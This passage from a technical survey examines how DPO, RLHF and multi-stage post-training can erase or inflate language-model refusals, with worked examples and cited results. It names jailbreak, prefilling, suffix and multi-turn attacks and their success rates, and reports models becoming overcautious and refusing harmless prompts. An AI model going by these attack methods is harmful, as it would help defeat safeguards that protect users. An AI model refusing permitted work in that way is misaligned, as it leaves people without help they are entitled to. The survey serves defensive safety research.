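A developer could also train for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards. The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the first stage uses a safety reward $r_s$ with coefficient $\beta_1$. The second uses a helpfulness reward $r_h$ with coefficient $\beta_2$, and takes the policy from the first stage as its reference. If both stages reach their optimum, the result is

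$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_s(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_h(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right).$$

Training once on a weighted sum of the two rewards would give the same policy, so in this ideal case the order makes no difference.

In the simpler case with only a refusal and a plan, suppose the SFT model refuses the robbery prompt 20% of the time. The safety reward favours the refusal by 4, the helpfulness reward favours the plan by 3, and both KL coefficients are 1. The safety stage raises the refusal rate to 93%, and the helpfulness stage, with the safety-trained model as its reference, lowers it to 40%. If the helpfulness stage instead uses the original SFT model as its reference, the safety reward drops out of the formula and the optimal refusal rate is only 1.2%. The choice of reference policy for a later stage can therefore determine how much of an earlier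 stage's effect remains.

Real training also covers only a sample of prompts. If a helpfulness stage contains no harmful prompts, its reward doesn't fall when the model stops refusing them, so refusals can change as a side effect of other updates. Llama 2's developers saw similar forgetting when they trained the third version of their RLHF model only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions appeared to fix this, although they published no figures. For refusals, the equivalent would be to keep some harmful prompts, and some harmless prompts that resemble them, in every later stage.

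Training for safety last avoids the problem of a later helpfulness stage, and it can require little data. Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr further on about 1,500 prompts that it had answered harmfully. With the bi-factorial method, the share of harmless responses rose from 62.9% to 88.8%, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 11.0 to 14.4. Plain DPO on the same prompts reached 74.4% and 13.1. Neither measure would detect new refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which are the main risk of ending on a safety stage.

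### Safety data in open recipes

Most developers can't avoid training in sequence, because modern post-training has several stages. The fully open *Olmo 3* models (2025), for example, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, which gives them a reason to keep this order. Developers can still mix safety data into the individual stages.

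*Tulu 3* (2024), which uses the same three stages, lists the sources of its prompts. Safety and "non-compliance" prompts, which include requests the model should decline for reasons other than safety, made up 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts for SFT and 63,695 of the 425,145 available for DPO. The final models did not all use the whole DPO pool. Mathematics made up about 36% of the SFT prompts, three times the share for safety. The last two columns of the table show the average score on six safety tasks after each stage.

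| Stage | Share of safety prompts | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 11.8% | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| RLVR | – | 85.5 | 88.3 |

Safety scores fell at every stage, while the average over all benchmarks rose from 60.6 to 65.1 for the smaller model and from 72.6 to 76.2 for the larger one. The safety scores had started unusually high, and the final models still scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 models of the same size, which scored 75.2 and 76.5.

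Most of the fall in safety came during DPO, even though safety prompts made up a larger share of the data there than in SFT. The preference labels may be part of the reason. Movva and colleagues found that responses in the Tulu 3 preference mixture were more likely to be chosen when they fulfilled requests that violated content guidelines. RLVR reduced safety by a further 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

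Safety prompts can also differ from the rest of the mix in ways that their share doesn't measure. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training that draws on Olmo 3's instruction data, points out that nearly all the short task requests in safety data can be paired with refusals. If most of the helpful examples are longer or have a different form, a model could learn to refuse short requests, whatever they ask for. A developer can check for this by comparing the length and form of refused and answered prompts, then add short, harmless requests with helpful responses where they are missing.

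## Training refusals with DPO, and how refusal rates can fall

The preference labels may partly explain why the Tulu 3 models became less safe at the DPO stage. But the DPO loss can also lower a model's refusal rate even when no pair in the dataset has a harmful answer chosen over a refusal.

### One DPO step on a refusal pair

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, that is, the directions in which a change in the weights raises each one fastest. A DPO step on a single pair moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, and leaving out a common positive factor, the effects are

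$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle,$$

$$\Delta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2.$$

The second expression is a squared length, so the gap between the two log-probabilities always widens. The first expression can have either sign. If the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways, the inner product of their gradients is large, and lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one.

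Suppose the model has three possible answers to the robbery prompt: refusal A, which offers debt advice; refusal B, which just declines; and the robbery plan. The figures are invented, and the loss uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Robbery plan | Refusal rate | DPO loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.69 |
| A preferred to B, good outcome | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.64 |
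| A preferred to B, bad outcome | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.64 |
| A preferred to the plan | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 94% | 0.64 |

For the pair with two refusals, A ends up three times as likely as B in both outcomes. The loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same whether the model still refuses 80% of the time or only 40%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that the loss is lowest when the rejected response has a probability near zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

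Refusal A also becomes less likely in the last row, but its lost probability goes to the other refusal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement *benign* when the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* when it moves to much worse ones.

### Models trained only to refuse

Razin and colleagues first looked for catastrophic displacement in the simplest setting they could construct. They used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked whether it would say a certain statement, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. The shift towards "Yes" was brief, and within 25 steps nearly all the probability had moved to other spellings of "no". When Llama 3 8B was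 trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues explain this using the vector that a language model stores for each token in its final layer. They show that a token gains more log-probability the more its vector points in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning, so the result can point towards "Yes".

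They then trained two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model chose between the two. The researchers held out 15% of the prompts for testing and ran DPO on the rest for one epoch, with $\beta = 0.1$. The data included no helpfulness pairs that could have pulled the models towards complying.

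Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on the test prompts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama wrote two short refusals before training but wrote the email afterwards.

The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, as in a pair of "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

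This test was harsh in one respect, because Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell over the epoch, $5 \times 10^{-6}$. A lower rate might lose fewer refusals. They also don't claim that the failure is universal, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. Still, the loss fell while the models became less safe, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought the training had worked.

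### The CHES score

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues compare the model's internal representations of the two responses. At every position in a response, the network produces a *hidden embedding*, a vector from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Let $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$ be the averages of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. The length-normalised *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

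$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l \rangle - \|\bar h_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the expression for the preferred response's log-probability above, with embeddings in place of gradients and the sign reversed. A higher score therefore predicts a larger fall. In a two-dimensional toy example, refusal A has the average embedding (3, 1), refusal B has (3, 0.5) and the robbery plan has (0.5, 3). The pair of refusals scores $9.5 - 10 = -0.5$, while refusal A paired with the plan scores $4.5 - 10 = -5.5$.

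The original score uses sums instead of averages, so it is sensitive to response length. In ordinary preference data, the pairs with the highest original scores often had a rejected response that was longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues tested the original score on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by training models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher the group's score, the more the log-probability of the preferred responses fell. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

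Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a score computed for one model may not hold for another. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, for example that training can move each embedding freely. The main evidence for the score is that it worked in these experiments.

### Filtering pairs or adding an SFT term

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. One was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, most of which contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The other was to keep every pair and add an SFT term, which rewards the model for making the preferred response likelier in absolute terms:

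$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

In the three-response example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the good outcome for the pair of refusals has a loss of 0.69 and the bad outcome 0.76, so the loss now favours the good one. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each model by trying three values and keeping the one with the highest refusal rate.

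They also trained on "gold" pairs, made from human-labelled responses from many models, in which a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses, in nats.

| DPO training data | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
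| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, but the preferred responses still became much less likely. This displacement was presumably benign, with probability moving to other refusals. A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a warning sign, and sampling responses is the only way to tell whether the model has become less safe.

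The SFT term may have helped less because some pairs contain two non-refusals. In those pairs the preferred response complies with a harmful request, and the SFT term trains the model to imitate it. Filtering removes most of these pairs, but it leaves fewer than 20 of the roughly 370 training pairs, so the model trained far less. That may explain why it kept its original refusals, but not why it refused more than it did before training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

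*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term largely prevents the probability of preferred responses from falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other divergences, intended to stop the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses from heading towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the weights that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, because widening the gap between them does not reliably achieve this when the responses are similar.

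### The limits of β in DPO

$\beta$ does not necessarily limit how far a DPO policy can drift, even though DPO's loss comes from the RLHF objective. The derivation relies on a formula for the optimal policy that covers every possible response, but DPO computes its loss on only the two responses in each training pair.

In the three-response example, the good outcome for the pair of refusals is 0.10 nats from the reference policy and the bad outcome is 0.43 nats. RLHF would treat the two outcomes differently. A policy that gives the plan 60% of the time would often produce it during training, and each time the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would subtract $\beta \log 3$ from the reward. DPO never samples the plan, so if the plan appears in no pair, both outcomes have the same loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. However, $\beta$ does affect how wide the gap between the preferred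 and the rejected response must be before the loss stops widening it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that a DPO policy can be arbitrarily far from the reference policy even when it satisfies the paper's assumption about how well its implicit reward has been learned. The paper measures this distance by the KL divergence with the reference policy first, the reverse of the order in the RLHF penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. Safety data nearly always cover them poorly, because each pair contains only two of the many ways to refuse or comply.

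*Suan* tested the effect of $\beta$ directly by training Llama 3.1 with DPO at several values. Changing $\beta$ did not predictably limit drift. At $\beta = 0.01$, response quality collapsed, so the rate of harmful answers was no longer a useful measure of safety.

The paper's own method adds a penalty on the movement of each response in the pair:

$$\sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\rho_\theta(y)\big).$$

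For the pair of refusals, this penalty is 0.08 in the good outcome and 0.23 in the bad one. It still covers only the responses in the pair, but if their probabilities stay close to their starting values, little probability can move to other responses. With this penalty, a larger $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference in every test.

*Suan* also contains evidence in DPO's favour. It fine-tuned pretrained models from eight families, then applied DPO to pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and *SafeDPO* were among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, even though both made preferred responses much less likely in the run where the study measured this. The drawbacks were more refusals of harmless prompts and lower quality. Displacement can evidently occur when a model refuses too much as well as when it refuses too little.

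### A dual objective for refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, criticise DPO for a different reason. The strength with which it pushes a refusal up depends on the weight

$$\frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)^\beta}{\rho_\theta(y_w)^\beta + \rho_\theta(y_l)^\beta},$$

which shrinks as the gap between the responses grows. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the log-ratios are 10 nats apart. Responses of a few hundred tokens can reach such a gap easily, and the harmful response can supply all of it by becoming less likely. Training then almost stops, however unlikely the refusal still is.

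Their method separates the two jobs. One part is SFT on refusals, which pushes the refusal up without this shrinking weight. Before each refusal, the researchers insert the opening words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway and decline. The other part pushes harmful answers down:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This is *negative preference optimization*, which resembles DPO without a preferred response. The combination is called DOOR. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the probabilities that a DPO-trained model and the reference model give to each token. Both versions also train on ordinary instructions, weighted four times as heavily as the safety part, to preserve the model's other abilities.

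The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A suffix attack adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. A multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. The training data for all the trained models in the table included the inserted harmful openings.

| Training | Prefilling attack succeeds | Suffix attack succeeds | Multi-turn attack succeeds | XSTest refusal rate |
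|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DPO did not make this model less safe. Its pairs set a safe response against a harmful one, which avoids the problem of pairing two similar refusals. But plain SFT did far better than DPO against prefilling attacks, and the dual objective improved on SFT by less than two percentage points. Most of the dual objective's advantage over DPO on these attacks seems to come from directly imitating refusals after harmful openings. The part of the objective that makes harmful answers less likely helped more against suffix attacks, and none of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks.

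Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the tokens of a safe response *lower* probability than the model did before DPO. DPO mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of the response, whereas the more robust models had also changed at later positions and had moved further from the original model overall. A small divergence from the starting model therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe if the starting model was unsafe.

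Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, apply a similar idea to models that reason before answering. They first fine-tune the models on examples that explain step by step why a request is harmful. Their version of DPO then gives different weights to the reasoning and the final answer, so training can concentrate on whichever is worse. These models resisted a range of disguised harmful requests better than models trained with ordinary DPO.

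### Safety pairs from the model itself or from other models

A developer who wants each pair to contain one refusal and one harmful answer may have to get the refusal from another source, such as human writers or a stronger model. Several recent studies differ on whether this is a good idea.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) compares two sources of refusals for training a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In the first, people wrote the preferred refusals, and the rejected responses were the model's own answers. In the second, the model wrote the refusals itself, following instructions in the system prompt. The human refusals were text the model was very unlikely to produce, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. The model's own refusals had neither effect, so the team used those, with $\beta = 0.1$.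 The report gives no figures for this comparison.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from. They tested the models on harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results. The last column is the share of responses without a stock refusal phrase.

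| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful answers | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Original dataset, chosen by people | Original dataset | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 85% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first two rows. Pairing a stronger model's answer with one from the model being trained gave by far the worst results, although scores on general benchmarks hardly differed between datasets. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to imitate superficial features of the stronger model's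 writing instead of learning what is safe.

They couldn't identify those features. Matching the responses for length or relevance, or removing formatting marks, left the rate of harmful answers about the same or slightly higher. Some of the benefit of self-generated data may come from labelling the responses properly. In the last two rows, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. In the second row, the responses also came from many models, but a reward model had judged them, and the results were much closer to those of self-generated pairs.

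Training on responses from all 11 models produced more explicit refusals than training on the model's own responses, but also more harmful answers. A developer who counted only refusal phrases would have chosen the less safe dataset.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that refusals borrowed from other models can work well. To build their dataset, *Egida*, they rewrote 2,949 harmful requests using 18 *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's safety training. They gave the training requests to four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and kept the unsafe answers as rejected responses. They then paired each one with a safe response from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small.

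After DPO, jailbreaks succeeded 10% to 30% less often on topics and attack styles that had not appeared in training. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 preference pairs. At current cloud prices, the longest of the main runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. The classifier that judged the responses agreed with human reviewers 78% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with one another.

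*Egida* pairs another model's answer with the model's own, as in the worst rows of Wang and colleagues' table, but its rejected answer is always unsafe. It also contains no pairs of two refusals like those that harmed Razin and colleagues' models. For the smaller models, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, one-fiftieth of the rate in Razin and colleagues' main experiment. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered most. Together they suggest using the model's own responses where possible, making sure the two responses in each pair really differ in safety, and giving less weight to where the refusal comes from.

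The side effect that Li and colleagues reported also appeared with *Egida*. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, the large Llama model refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When the researchers enlarged the dataset to 50,000 pairs, the small Llama model refused up to 35% of the broader set of these prompts and 70% of the hardest ones, while the large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable. The researchers advise against mixing safe data into this kind of training, but the Llama results are a reason to be cautious about that advice.

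### Checks before, during and after DPO

Before training, a developer can count the pairs on harmful prompts in which both responses are refusals or neither is. In the invented audit table earlier, three quarters of the pairs on harmful prompts were of this kind, which is close to the mix that failed for Razin and colleagues. The count should use the responses that will go into training, because a dataset regenerated from a safer model will contain more pairs of refusals. If a prompt produces two refusals, the developer can sample again until one response complies, or drop the prompt, since the model already declines it reliably. Pairs meant to teach a polite refusal over a scolding one will inevitably be similar. If the developer needs those pairs, it is sensible to add an SFT term, provided that every preferred response is safe enough to imitate. The CHES score can then help find problem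 pairs that the count misses.

Plotting the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately during training shows whether both are falling, since the gap between them will usually look healthy even then. If both fall, the developer needs to know which responses are becoming more likely. One way to find out is to track the log-probabilities of a fixed set of refusals and harmful answers that appear in no preference pair. If the preferred responses become less likely while these other refusals become more likely, the change is probably harmless, but a rise in the harmful answers is a reason to stop training.

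DPO generates no text during training, so measuring the refusal rate requires a separate test in which the model responds to harmful prompts it has not trained on. The test should be run before the first update and at short intervals afterwards. Razin and colleagues' models trained on about 370 pairs in batches of 32, so they lost their refusals within about a dozen updates. The test set should also be large enough to give a precise rate. At a refusal rate of 80%, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way with 65 prompts, and about 4 with 400. A judge should mark responses that give harmful help as well as refusals. The test should also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the small Llama model trained on 50,000 pairs could have looked like a success on harmful prompts alone.

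## How optimising a reward can erase refusals, and what the KL penalty does about it

DPO can lose refusals because its loss covers only the responses in the training pairs. RLHF avoids this weakness because it scores the responses the policy generates and penalises drift from the reference model on those same responses. However, RLHF can still remove refusals, sometimes by maximising its objective as intended.

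### A small reward gap and a fairly likely refusal

Suppose the SFT model refuses the robbery prompt 95% of the time and otherwise gives the plan. This time the reward model scores the plan 1 point higher than the refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means labellers would choose the plan 73% of the time, which is plausible if most of them were judging helpfulness.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite the formula for the optimal policy in terms of the odds between two responses. Let $p_0$ be the refusal rate of the reference policy and $g$ the reward gap in favour of complying. The refusal rate $p$ of the optimal policy then satisfies

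$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

A refusal rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. With $g = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, optimising the reward subtracts $g/\beta = 5$ from the log-odds, leaving −2.06, which is a refusal rate of 11%. The table shows the result for other starting points with the same gap of 1.

| Refusal rate of the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
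|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 87% | 72% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 87% | 4% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, a refusal that starts at 95% almost disappears, while one that starts at 99.9% mostly survives. A refusal is *lightly reinforced* when its log-odds under the reference policy are small compared with $g/\beta$, so the same refusal can survive one training run and disappear in another where $g/\beta$ is larger. It drops to 50% when $\beta$ equals $g$ divided by those log-odds, which is about 0.34 for a refusal that starts at 95% and 0.14 for one at 99.9%.

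Ordinary tests can't measure this margin well once refusals are common. On 400 harmful prompts, a model that refuses 99.9% of the time and one that refuses 99.99% of the time would both usually have no failures. Yet after optimisation with $\beta = 0.1$, the first would refuse 4% of the time and the second 31%.

The KL penalty does take effect in these examples. Lowering the refusal rate from 95% to 11% raises the average reward by 0.84 and produces a divergence of 2.31 nats. At $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.46, so the change still increases the objective. Removing a 95% refusal rate completely produces a divergence of only 3 nats, and removing a 99.9% refusal rate produces 6.9. Bai and colleagues typically saw divergences of up to 100 nats, so either change would fit within that range.

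When $\beta$ is very small, the size of the reward gap hardly matters, because even a small gap makes the optimal policy strongly favour the better-scoring response. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes that response $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times more likely than an alternative that was equally likely at the start. Bai and colleagues used the same coefficient, but their policies can't have come close to the optimum. When training stops that far short, how long a developer trains matters as much as $\beta$.

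*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL term counteracts but does not change. In idealised training without a KL penalty, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. If refusing scores worse than complying, the log-odds of refusing would therefore fall at a constant rate. A refusal that starts at 99.9% probability would take a little more than twice as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 95%.

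With more than two possible responses, comparing the mean reward of refusals with that of compliant answers can also hide the risk that optimisation will erase refusals. Suppose the reference policy refuses 95% of the time, and its compliant answers score the same as the refusal except for one in a hundred, perhaps an unusually polished one, that scores 2 points higher. On average, complying scores only 0.02 more than refusing. With $\beta = 1$ the refusal rate hardly changes, but with $\beta = 0.2$ it falls to 8%, because the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the polished answer by more than 20,000 relative to the refusal.

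### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this arithmetic another way. In Bayesian inference, one multiplies the odds of a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to get a posterior. The formula for the optimal policy has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

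For the robbery prompt, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusing. At $\beta = 0.2$, a reward gap of 1 counts as evidence of 148 to 1 in favour of complying, so the posterior odds are about 8 to 1 for complying. If the prior odds had been 999 to 1, the posterior odds would still have been about 7 to 1 for refusing. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference.

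On this reading, $\beta$ reflects how much the developer trusts the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and the opposite extreme as treating the observation as "absolute truth". Without a penalty, the prior has no influence on the best policy, however firmly the SFT model refused.

The KL penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies whether or not they are safe. When the SFT model refused the robbery prompt only 20% of the time, a larger $\beta$ kept the refusal rate low even though the reward favoured refusing. If a developer relies mainly on the reward to teach refusals and the reference is an SFT model that refuses poorly, the penalty makes those refusals harder to teach.

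Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### What an average can hide

The formula describes one prompt at a time, but developers usually see a single divergence averaged over a batch. Suppose training cuts the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 5%. On each of those prompts the divergence is

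$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 0.9\log 19 \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}.$$

If harmful prompts make up 1% of the batch and the policy hasn't changed on the others, the average KL divergence across the batch is 0.0265 nats. That would be easy to miss on a chart where ordinary improvements in style account for several nats.

With a fixed $\beta$, this dilution doesn't weaken the penalty for abandoning refusals relative to the reward. Averaging shrinks the reward from harmful prompts by the same factor of 100, so the optimum for each prompt remains the one in the table. The dilution does matter when the developer adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold the average divergence near a target, a common practice mentioned in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). If the target were 5 nats, losing nearly all refusals would account for about half a percent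 of it.

If the training set contains no harmful prompts, the KL penalty is never computed on them, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts could fall to zero without adding to the reported divergence. Raising $\beta$ would not directly penalise that change.

Averaging over responses also hides rare behaviour. Suppose a policy's chance of giving the robbery plan rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The divergence on that prompt is only about 0.08 nats, but someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the plan at least once.

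Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme version for reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than the model it started from. It does this by producing responses with huge, mistaken scores just often enough to raise the average.

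Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. In one calculation, a policy that produced the highest-scoring text they could find 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would increase KL divergence by 13 nats and reward by only 0.026. Current reward models therefore probably don't meet the proof's conditions, though future ones might. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

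### What a small divergence can establish

A small divergence does guarantee something. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) set out how much. Let $U_\theta$ be the unsafe rate of the trained policy on a fixed distribution of prompts, $U_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy, and $\bar\kappa$ a bound on the average KL divergence on the same prompts. Then

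$$|U_\theta - U_{\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}.$$

The result follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Here the event is that a judge marks the response as unsafe. Applying the inequality to each prompt and then averaging gives the bound.

An average divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the change in the unsafe rate to 1 percentage point, and 0.02 nats limits it to 10 points. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it rules out no change. The limit applies in both directions, so a divergence small enough to rule out a large loss of safety also rules out a large improvement.

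The inequality applies only when the divergence and the change are measured on the same prompts. In the example with 1% harmful prompts, an average divergence of 0.0265 nats limits the change across the whole batch to 11.5 points. The actual change is 0.9 points across the batch, but 90 points on the harmful prompts alone. Bounding the change on those prompts requires the divergence on those prompts, which is 2.65 nats, too large for the bound to be useful.

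The KL penalty must also be measured in the context where the model will be used. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to be safer using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They set the KL penalty coefficient to $\beta = 0.04$. During training, every prompt came with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They then tested the model without the system prompt, because people who download an open model may not use one. The penalty measured drift only with the system prompt present, so it does not bound drift in ordinary chat without it.

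Their logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, on average. Responses were roughly 750 to 800 tokens long, so the divergence over a whole response could have reached about 1.5 nats, for which the formula gives a limit of 87 points. Using the per-token average instead would wrongly give a limit of 3 points. The logged values were also a biased estimate of the divergence, because the sampling settings changed the probabilities with which the model chose its tokens.

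In ordinary chat, the unsafe rate was 15.44% before training and 15.25% afterwards, with no detectable difference. Behaviour changed more clearly on a mathematics test, where the GRPO model gave no final answer to 49 of 200 problems, while the starting model and two models trained by other methods each left between 23 and 26 unanswered. This change occurred even though the logged divergence on safety prompts was tiny.

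Latif and colleagues also explain why this can happen. Let $u$ be the change in the model's weights. When it is small, the average divergence on the training prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F u,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, records how sensitive the model's responses to *those prompts* are to each direction of change. Directions that hardly affect them cost almost nothing.

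Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its responses to the training prompts depend on $a$ (Fisher value 1) and barely on $b$ (Fisher value 0.0001). Moving $b$ by 3 adds about 0.00045 nats of KL divergence on those prompts. If each unit of that movement also lowers the log-odds of refusing harmful prompts by 1, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 49%. More generally, Zhao states that KL control does not guarantee safety when the distribution of prompts shifts.

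### Three causes of lost refusals

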